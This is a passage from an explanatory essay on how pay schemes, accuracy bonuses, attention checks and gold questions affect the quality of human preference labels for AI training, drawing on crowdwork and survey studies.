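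Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) that a higher unconditional payment raised quality. According to Medical Xpress' *Rationalizations by low-paid microworkers raise questions of ethics, rigor* (2018), a Penn State study of Mechanical Turk workers found that lower-paid workers were more likely to reduce their effort. They also tended to overestimate how important their work was, apparently to make sense of doing it for so little.

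Robertson and Yoon (2019), in *You Get What You Pay For*, gave ten maths and logic questions to four groups of 250 people, paying one group a flat fee of 50 cents and another a flat fee of $1.50. They report that both the level and the structure of pay had substantial effects on performance, and that these effects varied with the type of question. Tripling the flat fee did not make people work longer, as both flat-fee groups averaged a little over six and a half minutes, but Robertson and Yoon warn that time can be a poor guide to effort. The higher fee may also have attracted more able people, since they advertised each fee as a separate job.

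### Why the studies disagree

Some tasks leave little room for improvement. The US workers in Aker and colleagues' study already answered more than 90% of questions correctly at $4 an hour, and Auer and colleagues' participants passed about 4.5 of 5 attention checks. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, point out that the early experiments used fairly easy tasks. Later experiments used effort-responsive tasks, on which trying harder produces better results, and quality rose with financial incentives. Checking two long answers for factual errors is surely effort-responsive, unlike choosing between a good answer and gibberish.

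Workers may also be careful at any wage because they fear rejection. A buyer on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for a task, and each refusal lowers the worker's approval rate, which other buyers use to screen applicants. If a buyer requires a 98% approval rate, a worker who has done 100 tasks no longer qualifies once three have been refused. Auer and colleagues think this explains why poorly paid workers still did decent work.

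Fear of rejection probably motivates raters less when they give preference labels. Andersen and Lau note that workers know a buyer can easily check a task with right and wrong answers, but that nobody can easily tell whether someone gave an honest opinion. A rater who chooses at random between two poems is therefore unlikely to have the work rejected. This is a reason to expect pay to matter more for preference data than it did in those surveys, although Andersen and Lau's participants also had little reason to fear rejection and were mostly attentive anyway.

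Pay also affects who takes the job. When *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* offered 25 cents for a category-learning task, one person completed it in 12 hours and two others dropped out. A very low offer may leave only people who enjoy the task and might do it carefully, and people who plan to click through it. Their work could average out to ordinary quality, so the buyer would see no effect of pay even though the workforce had changed.

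Mason and Watts suggested another explanation, that workers anchored on the pay on offer as a guide to what the job was worth. Those who earned more also thought they deserved more, so they were no more motivated. If this is right, people should respond more to a change in pay than to its level. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports this pattern for rewards tied to performance: their size alone made no difference, but a change in size between two similar tasks did. A buyer who cuts rates mid-project may therefore get worse work than one who paid the lower rate from the start.

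Local purchasing power explains Aker and colleagues' results from India more easily than anchoring does. Because $10 an hour buys more there, those workers may have had more reason to try hard and keep the buyer happy. If so, buyers should compare what they pay with what raters could earn locally, and a single global rate will motivate some raters much more than others.

Good pay doesn't guarantee attention, either. Saravanos and colleagues paid 564 of Mechanical Turk's most highly rated US workers over $22 an hour, and 22% still failed at least one attention check. That figure exaggerates the problem, because most of those who failed did so by not "strongly agreeing" that they had paid enough attention, so a conscientious person who merely agreed would count as inattentive. Only 31 people failed a check that asked, for example, whether they had ever consumed water, and 27 finished implausibly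 fast. The study had no lower-paid group for comparison, so it can't show whether the extra money helped.

### Pay that people can count on

A 2013 review of survey research by Eleanor Singer and Cong Ye found that incentives sent with a questionnaire raise response rates more than incentives promised for completing it, and that cash raises them more than gifts do. Few of the studies they reviewed looked at the quality of the answers, and most of those that did found that incentives had no effect on it.

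Enclosing a five-dollar bill with a questionnaire works well at raising response rates, even though people could keep the money without answering. This suggests that they feel they owe something in return, or that they don't quite trust promises of later payment. But a higher response rate shows only that more people answered. Similarly, if a vendor fills its projects faster after raising pay, that shows raters are more willing to take the work, but it doesn't show that their ratings are better.

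For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers in the US and kept 148 of 207 responses. The median minimum pay respondents would accept was $12 an hour. When asked what increases their effort, 73% chose bonuses and 49% chose higher pay. Some added that a bonus motivates them only if the requester who posted the task has a good reputation, because regular pay arrives within 30 days but a bonus depends on the requester's goodwill.

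Huang and colleagues recommend paying around $15 an hour but not much more, arguing that very high pay lowers quality. The evidence that it does is thin, resting largely on a worker's remark that people rush through very well-paid tasks to do as many as they can before others take them. This could easily happen when thousands of people compete for the same items, but a vendor could prevent it without cutting pay by reserving a fixed number of items for each rater.

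In the survey, 40% of respondents also said that a buyer's record of approving work affects how much effort they make. The threat of rejection may keep people careful, but buyers who reject work too freely seem to get less effort. Some 22% said that a buyer had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. Minimum times are easy to get around, since 42% said they wait them out by doing other things.

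All of these answers warrant some skepticism. About 70% of respondents said they earn more on Mechanical Turk than they could elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the median wage of $1.77 an hour that Huang and colleagues cite. The survey paid the equivalent of $15 an hour, but the researchers still dropped 59 responses as spam or incomplete.

### Hourly pay compared with piece rates

The best-known evidence on the unit of pay is the economist Edward Lazear's study of Safelite, an American company that moved its car windshield installers from hourly wages to piece rates in the mid-1990s. Output per worker rose by about 44%. Roughly half of the gain came from the same people working faster, and most of the rest came from changes in who worked there, since piece rates suit fast workers.

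*The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* reanalyzes an experiment in which people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. Everyone received a dollar, and some could also earn a cent for every 100 presses. Those people pressed more than the people who received only the dollar.

Neither the key-pressing result nor the Safelite result gives much support for paying raters by the item. Key presses don't vary in quality, so more of them is better. Windshields can be badly fitted, but customers bring them back, and Safelite's installers had to redo those jobs in their own time. Careless preference labels go into the reward model with all the others, and nobody can trace a slightly worse chatbot to a particular rater's careless work.

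Mason and Watts found that the form of payment affected quality even though the amount didn't. Workers did better work for less money under a quota, which paid them for completing a set amount, than under an equivalent piece rate. A buyer of preference data could similarly pay for each finished batch of, for example, 20 comparisons. But a rater could finish the batch by clicking any answers, whereas workers in the study had to solve puzzles correctly to finish theirs.

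No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters to hourly or per-item pay and compared their preference labels or critiques. This is surprising, because such an experiment would be cheap. A buyer could split 100 raters into two groups, pay one group 25 cents per comparison and the other $15 an hour, and include pairs in which one response contains a planted error.

The closest study on training data, by Hettiachchi and colleagues, compared several ways of paying for the same labels. Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around the faces in photographs containing 1 to 14 faces. The score is the average overlap between a worker's boxes and the correct ones, from 0 to 100, with missed faces counted as zero.

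| Pay | How it worked | Score | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 16 cents for 1 to 7 faces, 44 cents for 8 to 14 | 73.7 | 183 seconds |
| Per face | 4 cents for each face in the image, fixed in advance | 69.1 | 227 seconds |
| Low base plus top-up | 4 cents, then a top-up to 4 cents for each correct face | 59.5 | 243 seconds |

Flat pay gave the best result of the three schemes, although a purely selfish worker should have done worst under it, since skipping the tenth face in a crowd wouldn't reduce their pay. Scores fell as the number of faces rose, but they fell more steeply with the top-up. Hettiachchi and colleagues attribute this to the low guaranteed payment. Although they used an account with a 99% approval rate, workers still seemed unwilling to do much extra work for money that might never arrive. This fits with what Huang and colleagues' respondents said about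 bonuses.

It's less clear why pay per face did worse than flat pay. The platform listed images with different payments separately, so workers could choose, and they did the crowded, better-paid images first. Each scheme also had its own pool of workers, who could do as few or as many images as they liked, and only 24 people worked under flat pay. A few careful or careless workers could account for a gap of four or five points.

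Some comparisons of chatbot answers also take much more work than others. At 200 words a minute, reading an average pair of responses from HelpSteer3-Preference takes nearly three minutes. A flat rate of 25 cents per comparison would pay a careful rater about $5 an hour for that pair and much more for a pair of one-line answers. Raters would then have the most reason to skim the longest pairs, where careful reading matters most. Two or three price bands based on length, like the two bands in the face-drawing task, would remove much of this problem.

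### Quotas, time limits and unpaid time

Many AI training jobs advertise an hourly rate, which should reduce the temptation to rush. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out, however, that a vendor may run its workforce like a call center, with productivity quotas that let it offer clients a competitive price. A rater with a quota feels much the same pressure as someone paid per task, while the client sees only that the work is hourly.

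Time limits have a similar effect. In September 2025, *The Guardian* reported that a contract worker who rated Google's AI products had their time for each task cut from 30 minutes to 15. In that time, the worker had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words, and had begun to doubt the quality of the ratings. Reading two responses of that length takes about five minutes, so a rater could probably check a few simple facts in the time left but not a long list of obscure ones. A selfish rater would skim under either limit, so the shorter one mostly harms the work of people who would have used the extra time.

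Raters also do unpaid work. Auer and colleagues cite an estimate that the median Mechanical Turk worker earns about $2 an hour once the time spent looking for tasks and doing rejected work is included. Failing to pay for time spent reading instructions is the most likely to damage preference data. If a rater has to read guidelines for 20 unpaid minutes before an hour of work at $15, reading them properly cuts the real wage to $11.25 an hour. The rater therefore has a reason to skim, and may then apply the wrong criteria to every comparison.

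Paying each rater for those 20 minutes would cost the buyer $5. That adds about eight cents to the price of each label if the rater leaves after 60 comparisons, but less than one cent if good pay persuades them to stay for 600.

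## Bonuses for measured accuracy

Raters on an hourly wage don't gain by rushing, but they earn the same for careless work as for careful work. An accuracy bonus makes careful work pay better. In the simplest scheme, every rater receives base pay, and those whose measured accuracy reaches a threshold also receive a bonus. For example, a buyer might pay £1 for a batch of comparisons, plus 50p to anyone who gets both hidden test questions right.

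Researchers often pay bonuses for accuracy but rarely explain how they chose them. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. Of these, 52 mentioned bonuses, generally with amounts set by rule of thumb, and only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected their results.

### What the buyer can't see

Economists call the buyer's difficulty a principal-agent problem. A principal (the buyer) pays an agent (the rater) to do a job but can't see how hard the agent works. The buyer has to base the pay on the only results it can see, a sample such as the answers to n test questions.

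In the version that Liu and colleagues apply to raters, the rater chooses an effort level θ to maximize

expected benefit from pay − E(θ)

where E(θ) is what the effort costs the rater in time and trouble. The buyer wants to maximize the value of the data minus the pay, but the rater has to be willing to take the job and has to prefer the effort the buyer wants to any other level. Base pay can persuade someone to take the job. If it is the same for good and bad work, though, careful work pays better only if there is a bonus or a risk of losing the job.

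### How big a bonus has to be

Suppose careful raters get 95% of test questions right and careless ones get 75%. Being careful adds three minutes to a batch, which is worth 45p to a rater who could earn £9 an hour elsewhere. The buyer hides two test questions in the batch and pays a 50p bonus if the rater gets both right.

A careful rater earns the bonus 90% of the time (0.95²) and a careless one 56% of the time (0.75²). Being careful therefore raises expected pay by 17p (34% of 50p). But a rater who thinks only about money would still lose 28p by being careful.

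A two-question test works poorly because more than half of careless raters pass it. The table compares it with a ten-question test that requires nine correct answers to pass.

| Test | Careful raters who pass | Careless raters who pass | Gain from care with a 50p bonus | Bonus needed to cover 45p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 | 90% | 56% | 17p | £1.32 |
| 9 out of 10 | 91% | 24% | 33p | 67p |

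A better test halves the bonus the buyer needs to pay, but putting ten test questions in every batch would be wasteful because the buyer already knows the answers. The buyer could instead put two in each of five batches and pay one larger bonus at the end. That bonus would need to be about £3.36 to cover five batches of careful work, and careful raters would collect £3.07 on average. Five separate bonuses, each based on two questions, would cost £5.97. However, raters would wait longer for a single bonus, and many already doubt that bonuses will arrive.

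### The planted typos

Ho and colleagues tested accuracy bonuses in experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the main experiment, 1,000 workers each proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Workers accepted the job for 50 cents, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of six treatments, which combined three bonus rules with two kinds of base pay.

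Some workers got no bonus, some got an extra dollar whatever they did, and some got the dollar only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found. The base pay was either guaranteed to anyone who found at least one typo or offered on the usual terms, which let a buyer refuse to pay for poor work. Every article had a typo in its first few lines, so workers could secure the guaranteed pay with almost no effort.

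With ordinary base pay, workers offered the accuracy bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than those with no bonus. Workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more. Only about half the workers offered the accuracy bonus earned it, so total pay averaged $0.97 per worker, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the dollar.

It may seem odd that an unconditional dollar improved the work at all. The guarantee offers a clue. Among workers with no bonus, those with guaranteed pay found 1.5 fewer typos, and among those who all got the dollar, the guarantee reduced the count by 1.3. When the bonus depended on accuracy, the guarantee made no significant difference. Ho and colleagues conclude that workers treat ordinary pay as if it depended on quality, because they fear rejection. In their model, a worker chooses the quality q that maximizes

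p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the base pay, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of producing work of that quality. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. A guarantee makes the chance of receiving the base pay 100% even for poor work, so that pay no longer gives the worker a reason to try harder. This suggests that a buyer who promises never to reject work should make something else depend on quality.

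Another possible explanation is gratitude, since workers learned about the extra dollar only after accepting the job. The researchers tested this with a task in which workers judged whether pairs of images were identical. Workers did about equally well whether they were offered $1.50 from the start or 50 cents followed by a surprise dollar, and both groups did better than those who got only 50 cents. Workers did best when offered 50 cents plus a dollar for judging at least 80% of the pairs correctly.

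Further proofreading experiments varied the threshold and the size of the bonus. Workers offered a bonus for finding at least 25% of the typos that others found caught 1.1 more typos than workers offered no bonus, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Those with a 75% threshold caught 1.2 more. A threshold of 100% had no clear effect, perhaps because some workers gave up.

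Workers who had to find "at least 5 typos" found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25% of the typos others found, even though 25% of all 20 typos is five. The workers didn't know the total, so the percentage may have sounded more demanding. People may simply stop when they reach an exact, low pass mark.

A bonus of five cents had little or no effect. Across all the amounts tested, an extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more typos found, with diminishing returns. A gain of one or two typos out of 20 is modest for a bonus worth twice the base pay.

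### When trying harder doesn't help

Bonuses that reward effort can improve results only if the task is effort-responsive, meaning that people do it better when they try harder. Ho and colleagues used time as a rough measure of effort. Among proofreaders with no bonus, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found. The researchers then tested bonuses on two tasks where time and quality were not significantly related, and the bonuses did not improve results on either task.

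In one experiment, 220 people transcribed handwriting. Those without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room for improvement. In the other, 400 people transcribed short audio clips of speakers with heavy accents. Those without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right, but bonuses for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% accuracy made no significant difference, presumably because a one-dollar bonus couldn't help people make out words they didn't understand.

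A task can therefore be too easy or too hard for a bonus to help. Ho and colleagues suggest that buyers run a small pilot at a fixed rate and plot time against quality. This is a cheap first check, but raters who take longer may also be more conscientious or skilled. Asking a random half of the raters to spend twice as long would show more directly whether extra effort helps.

### Clear rules compared with bonuses

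On some tasks, extra effort improves the results more when the instructions are better. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024), 307 people each looked at 100 photographs of building entrances and decided whether a wheelchair user could get in without meeting a barrier. One group received only a general standard, that wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help. A second received full rules, which allowed a doorstep of up to 2 cm and required ramps to have a handrail. A third received rules that left out those two details.

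Half the people in each group could also earn a £3 bonus. The researchers picked ten of each person's answers at random and paid the bonus if at least eight were correct.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 seconds |
| Full rules | 85.6% | 2.95 seconds |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 seconds |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 seconds |

Compared with the general standard, full rules raised accuracy by 14%, or 10.7 percentage points. The bonus raised it by 1.9 points, which Laux and colleagues report as 3%, although their averages give 2.4%. The bonus also slowed people down more, by 27% compared with 15% for the rules. For each percentage point of accuracy gained, the bonus took about ten times as much extra time as the rules, and the buyer had to pay the bonus as well. The size of the bonus probably doesn't explain the small gain, because £3 is a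 lot for a task that took under five minutes on average.

The comparison favors the rules because the researchers used them to decide which answers were correct. Someone with only the general standard might reasonably think that a ramp without a handrail was fine, and would be marked wrong however carefully they looked. Much of the 14% therefore probably comes from knowing the buyer's criteria. This still benefits a buyer who wants raters to apply those criteria, as long as writing the rules doesn't cost too much. Laux and colleagues did not measure that cost.

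The bonus made a significant difference only for people with full rules, who reached about 87% accuracy with it. They were also the only group in which taking longer went with higher accuracy. This makes sense, because spending more time on a photograph doesn't help people apply a handrail rule they haven't been told about. A buyer should probably fix the instructions before spending money on bonuses.

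In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect, but requiring people to correct the errors they flagged led them to accept more of the wrong suggestions.

Checking AI suggestions is hard to reward. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a person whose effort improves the result only when the AI has made an error. If the AI is wrong on 5% of items, approving everything gives 95% accuracy, and perfect checking adds only five percentage points. A bonus for overall accuracy therefore pays almost as much for approving everything as for checking it, and the difference shrinks as the AI improves.

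### Why raters drift towards the pass mark

The worked example above had only careful and careless raters, but raters can also fall somewhere in between. Suppose a rater can choose any accuracy from 75% to 95%, and each extra percentage point costs them 2.25p in effort, so the full 20 points still cost 45p. The buyer pays a £1 bonus for getting at least 85% of the test questions right. The table shows the rater's most profitable accuracy for tests of different lengths, with the bonus and the cost of effort held fixed.

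| Test questions | Accuracy the rater chooses | Chance of missing the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 87.5% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 86.0% | 0.25% |

A longer test measures accuracy more precisely, so the rater can work closer to the pass mark. If the rater stayed at 90.5% accuracy, the chance of missing the bonus on a 1,000-question test would be less than one in ten million. Because the rater works less carefully, the chance is nearly 1%.

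Liu and colleagues prove that this happens under fairly general conditions. Let τ be the pass mark and W the bonus. In their simplest case, the score on each item follows a bell curve around the rater's effort θ, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected gain from a little more effort, per unit of effort, is then

W × √(n/2π) × e^(−n(θ − τ)²/2)

This is also a bell curve, centered on the pass mark, and it gets taller and narrower as the number of test questions n increases. Near the pass mark, a bit more effort greatly improves the chance of a bonus. Well above it, the rater would almost certainly pass anyway, so more effort gains them nearly nothing. The rater stops where the gain equals the cost of the extra effort, at a distance above the pass mark of roughly

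√(log n / n)

At that distance, the chance of failing shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If effort stayed fixed, that chance would shrink exponentially, as e^(−cn) for some constant c.

The buyer can prevent the drop in effort by raising the pass mark towards the desired quality as the test gets longer. But this keeps good raters close to the pass mark, so the risk of failing still falls at the slow rate. Liu and colleagues show that no bonus with only two pay levels can guarantee a faster rate.

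The risk matters to the buyer because most people dislike uncertain pay and want more money on average to accept it. A companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compares the buyer's results with an ideal in which the buyer can see effort directly. With a pass-mark bonus, the shortfall from this ideal also shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). The shortfall can be zero if raters don't mind risk, and it shrinks exponentially if they can choose only from a few fixed levels of effort, but neither assumption seems very realistic.

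More test questions can't make up for a lenient pass mark. If a buyer wants 90% accuracy but sets the mark at 80%, raters mostly learn from a long test that 81% is enough.

### Bonuses that rise with the score

A buyer can pay for each correct answer instead of setting a pass mark. The companion paper shows that the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of test questions, and that no other payment rule makes it shrink faster. Going from 100 to 1,000 questions cuts the shortfall to a tenth, compared with about a quarter under a pass-mark bonus.

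Those rates describe long tests, so they don't show which scheme is better with ten questions. Proportional pay can also be expensive. In the earlier example, care raises the expected score on a ten-question test from 7.5 to 9.5, so the buyer has to pay 22.5p per correct answer to cover its 45p cost. Careful raters would collect £2.14 on average, and careless ones £1.69. The buyer could take £1.69 off the base pay to compensate, but that would make more of the rater's income uncertain. Workers did poorly on the face-drawing task in the previous section when most of their pay came as a top-up.

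One compromise in Kaur and colleagues' review is to pay raters in proportion to their score above a threshold. If the buyer pays 27p for each correct answer after the seventh, careful work is again worthwhile for raters, and careful raters earn about 67p. This is only slightly more expensive than the single bonus for nine correct answers, which costs about 61p per careful rater. It also gives raters who think they have already made two mistakes a reason to keep trying.

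### Preferences without right answers

Liu and colleagues point out in the companion paper that preference data often has no true label to check against. Two people can reasonably prefer different poems, for example, whereas a misspelled word is wrong whoever reads it.

A buyer could pay raters for matching the choices of its own staff or other raters, but this would give raters who are meant to represent the public a reason to hide their real opinions.

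A bonus based only on gold questions with nearly certain answers is safer because it doesn't reward any particular taste in poems. It can still encourage raters to read the poems carefully, provided they can't tell which comparisons count. Liu and colleagues warn that if raters can tell, they may save their effort for the gold questions.

### Work that nobody measures

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom raised a broader version of this objection in 1991. When a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, strong incentives for the measured parts draw effort away from the rest, so a flat wage can be better than a bonus.

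Suppose a rater spends two minutes choosing between responses and one minute explaining the choice. If a bonus for correct choices leads the rater to move 40 seconds from the explanation to the choice, measured accuracy may rise while the explanations become useless. A buyer who wants accurate choices and useful explanations has to score both, at least on a sample, or keep the bonus small enough that raters don't neglect the explanations.

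The objection is weaker when all the parts depend on the same effort. Someone who has found the factual error in a response has already done most of the work of explaining it. The objection is stronger when the buyer wants something hard to score, such as a fresh observation about a story's pacing. Ho and colleagues based their bonus only on typos found, so their results don't show whether workers neglected anything else.

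### Whether bonuses spoil the enjoyment

Some psychologists argue that paying people for performance can weaken their intrinsic motivation, such as enjoyment or pride in doing a job well. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. Students offered a large enough bonus for correct answers did better than those offered no bonus, but those offered a very small one did worse.

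The crowding-out theory applies mainly to work that people find interesting. According to Laux and colleagues, several reviews of the research agree that financial incentives improve performance on uninteresting work but disagree about interesting work. They assumed that people don't find labelling photographs of doorways interesting, which seems reasonable. Crowding out is a bigger concern with a novelist who enjoys comparing short stories, or with volunteers who give feedback because they want better models.

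Even for those people, the evidence is stronger against tiny bonuses than against bonuses in general. A penny for each correct answer is too little to compensate a rater for taking extra care, but it may still make them see the work as a way to earn small amounts of money.

### Which preference tasks reward effort

No large published study seems to have measured how much preference labels improve with extra effort. The table gives best guesses for several kinds of comparison, based mainly on Ho and colleagues' four tasks.

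| Comparison | Does trying harder help? | Is a bonus likely to help? |
|---|---|---|
| Two long answers, one with an error the rater can look up | Yes, like proofreading | Yes, if the buyer already knows the error |
| Two programs that the rater can run | Yes, testing reveals faults | Yes, if the buyer has tested them |
| A good answer and gibberish | Hardly, like easy handwriting | No |
| Two proofs the rater can't follow | Hardly, like the audio clips | No, the buyer needs a different rater |
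| Two decent poems | Perhaps, but nobody can score the result | Only indirectly, through other items |

The first row of the table is less certain than it looks. More effort should make fact-checking more accurate, yet bonuses had no consistent effect when Beck and colleagues had people check emissions figures. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught its errors more reliably, so some of the others may have trusted the figures too much to check them properly.

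In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters checked whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were true. Without help, their average accuracy was 75.1%. Search results and quotations from an AI assistant improved accuracy on items where the AI was unsure, but the improvement disappeared as the raters gained experience.

Extra effort can improve one rater's accuracy on a comparison without improving another's. A mathematician who misses a gap in a proof when skimming may find it on a second reading, while a layperson could read the proof ten times and still miss it. If a buyer offered both the same accuracy bonus, it would give the mathematician a reason to read carefully, but any bonus the layperson earned would be for a lucky guess.

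## Attention checks and questions with known answers

A buyer has to identify careful and careless raters before it can reward the first group or stop hiring the second. Buyers mostly use four methods. The table gives an example of each, based on the Everest comparison.

| Instrument | Example | What it measures | Who can pass without being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed item | The user's question ends with "Please select Response 2" | Whether the rater read that sentence | Someone who skims and notices the odd sentence |
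| Gold question | The buyer knows that 100 °C is wrong and records whether the rater picks Response 1 | Accuracy on similar items | Someone whose shortcut gives the right answer |
| Repeated item | The same pair comes back an hour later | Whether the rater's choice is stable | Someone who always follows the same simple rule |
| Response time | The rater clicks 12 seconds after the pair appears | How long the page was open | Someone who waits before clicking |

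An instructed item, which tells the rater which answer to choose, tests reading but not judgment, because a rater can follow the instruction without knowing anything about the subject. A gold question, which has a known correct answer, tests both, so a failure is harder to interpret. For example, a rater could read every word of a question about the boiling point of water on Everest and still fail it because they don't know that air pressure matters.

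Survey researchers have used measures of attentiveness for years and still disagree about them. Berinsky, Frydman and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Attentiveness in Self-Administered Surveys*, divide them into direct measures, such as instructed items, and indirect ones, such as response times. They list validating the measures and choosing cutoffs among the remaining difficulties. Blatte and Schaffner (2026), in *Surviving the screens*, point out that none of the ten or more common measures in that review can confirm that someone was inattentive, so researchers can only compare one imperfect measure with another.

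*Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys* (Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues, 2019) found that four attention checks are enough to identify inattentive respondents. That is a rule of thumb for surveys people complete in one sitting. Someone who rates responses for six weeks may be careful in the first week and bored by the fifth, so a buyer of ratings probably has to keep checking.

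### Fast readers and slow skimmers

Response times are the easiest of the four to collect, because the rating software records them anyway. *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths* (Rettig and Blom, 2024) tested them against a direct check on 4,026 members of a German online panel recruited from the general population.

Members of a survey panel saw a question about whether Germany should leave the European Union, below a text that told them to click the survey's logo instead of answering. Hardly anyone would click the logo by accident, so those who did had almost certainly read the instruction. Each person was randomly assigned a version of the text, which ranged from 58 to 347 words. The pass rate was 79% for the shortest version and 41% for the longest. An average pair of responses in HelpSteer3-Preference is longer than even the longest version, although raters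 are paid to read it.

Rettig and Blom then applied a common rule that treats anyone who spends less than 300 milliseconds per word as inattentive. The rule and the logo test agreed on 83% of people. Another 10% were "too fast" but had clicked the logo, and 7% were slow enough but hadn't. Almost a quarter of the people the rule would have excluded had passed the logo test. Of this group, 44% were highly educated, compared with 33% of the whole sample, probably because they read faster. A few may have been skimming and happened to spot the instruction.

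Applied to preference data, this cutoff would require raters to spend nearly three minutes on an average HelpSteer3-Preference pair. It would flag fast readers and raters who sensibly stop at a fatal error in the first line. A ten-second cutoff would avoid flagging these raters, but it would catch only people who barely looked at the page, and many workers already wait out minimum times before submitting.

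In Rettig and Blom's study, people who passed the logo test took longer when the text was longer, while those who failed took about as long whatever its length. This suggests that a buyer with hundreds of comparisons from each rater could make better use of the same timing data by checking whether a rater's time rises with the length of the responses. It should rise for a fast reader, but not for someone who always clicks after 20 seconds. This check would still need testing on preference data, where a rater might also slow down because two short answers are hard to tell apart.

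### Bad data from people who pass

For *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?* (2023), Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues ran much the same survey on the platform four times, always with US-based workers who had approval rates of at least 95%. They discarded 2.4% of the responses in 2013, 12.4% in 2019 and 88.8% in 2022.

The survey included two simple reading questions as attention checks. In 2022, the researchers discarded the surveys of 222 people, 69 of whom had answered both questions correctly (31%, although the paper prints 27%). They kept the surveys of 28 people, 26 of whom had also answered both correctly. If the researchers had relied on the two checks alone, they would have kept 95 surveys, nearly three quarters of them bad.

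Marshall and colleagues think most of the decline came from workers with limited English, not from an increase in bad faith. One check asked where two characters called Greg and Homer worked. The survey text named the company four times, but several workers seem to have searched the web and answered "Kwik-E-Mart", a shop in *The Simpsons*. These workers aren't lazy, but they can't judge whether a paragraph of English reads well. A buyer who needs that skill should use gold questions that require it, because an instructed item tests only whether someone can follow a short sentence.

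The 2022 figure comes from 250 responses collected in about two hours on one platform, so it is weak evidence about vendors that screen their raters. But even good screening misses some inattentive people. Blatte and Schaffner studied a large American political survey after the polling firm YouGov had removed people who rushed, skipped too many questions or gave nonsensical answers. Between 4% and 6% of those who remained supported two opposite policies, such as both increasing and reducing the number of police. Only about 2% contradicted themselves on both topics tested, so most of those who gave contradictory answers seem to have been inattentive only some of the time.

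Raters can also sometimes recognize hidden checks, and some may pass by asking a chatbot.

### Who remains when people who fail are dropped

*Can we turn shirkers into workers?* (2016) describes the choice researchers face once they have identified inattentive people. Dropping them threatens external validity because the results may no longer apply to the wider population, but keeping them threatens internal validity because their answers may not measure what the researcher intended.

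In Rettig and Blom's panel, women, older people and more educated people were more likely to pass the logo test. Dropping everyone who failed would have removed 39% of the sample, raising the share of women from 48% to 52% and the share of highly educated people from 33% to 36%. Those changes are fairly small for such a large cut, but they would add up if a buyer repeated the filter on every batch.

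The time cutoff left the share of highly educated people almost unchanged because it dropped educated people who had read the text and kept less educated people who hadn't. A buyer who checks only the demographics would miss these mistakes.

Including careless respondents can distort the results for small groups. In the survey that Blatte and Schaffner studied, 839 of 60,000 respondents identified as transgender, and 29% of those contradicted themselves at least once, about three times the overall rate. Some people probably ticked the box carelessly, and even a few such people make up a large part of a small group. Among voters in this group, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 59 points with everyone included and by 69 points without those who contradicted themselves. A buyer of feedback could have the same problem when measuring which AI responses a small group of users prefers.

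How strict the checks should be depends on whom the raters represent. If they stand in for the developer's staff, the buyer loses little by dropping anyone who often fails. If they stand in for the public, it makes sense to replace each dropped rater with someone from a similar background and to compare the labels before and after. The buyer should also keep contested opinions out of the checks, because a gold question on whether a borderline request is harmful would exclude people for their views as well as for carelessness.

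### Choosing gold questions for preference data

In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues recommend that gold questions have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the work. In one of their examples of a bad gold question, two models give decent answers to "What is the history of the bed?" A careful rater could pick either, so the buyer can't use the choice to judge the rater's effort.

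To find suitable items cheaply, they use an existing reward model. For each pair, the model predicts the probability P that a person would prefer the first response, and the buyer calculates

certainty = |P − 1/2|

and keeps the pairs with the highest values. Liu and colleagues tried this on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model agreed with the recorded label on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. Some of the remaining answers could be wrong, so they suggest that experts check the shortlist.

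Experts should check gold questions for shortcuts as well as errors. If a reward model has learned to favor long responses, its most confident predictions will tend to be for pairs where the better response is also longer. If the gold questions come from those pairs, a rater who always picks the longer response could pass them all. The buyer can prevent this by choosing gold questions so that the shorter response is correct in about half of them.

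The two criteria also conflict somewhat. Most pairs in a preference dataset don't have a near-certain answer, so check questions chosen for certainty can't be typical of the work. Raters may do well on them and still struggle with the closer calls that make up most of their work.

### The Prolific experiment

Liu and colleagues compared gold questions with instructed items in an experiment on Prolific. They asked 90 people to choose the safer response in each of nine pairs, two of which were checks. Everyone received base pay, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both checks right. In the task description, the researchers mentioned the bonus and warned that the checks would look similar to the other questions.

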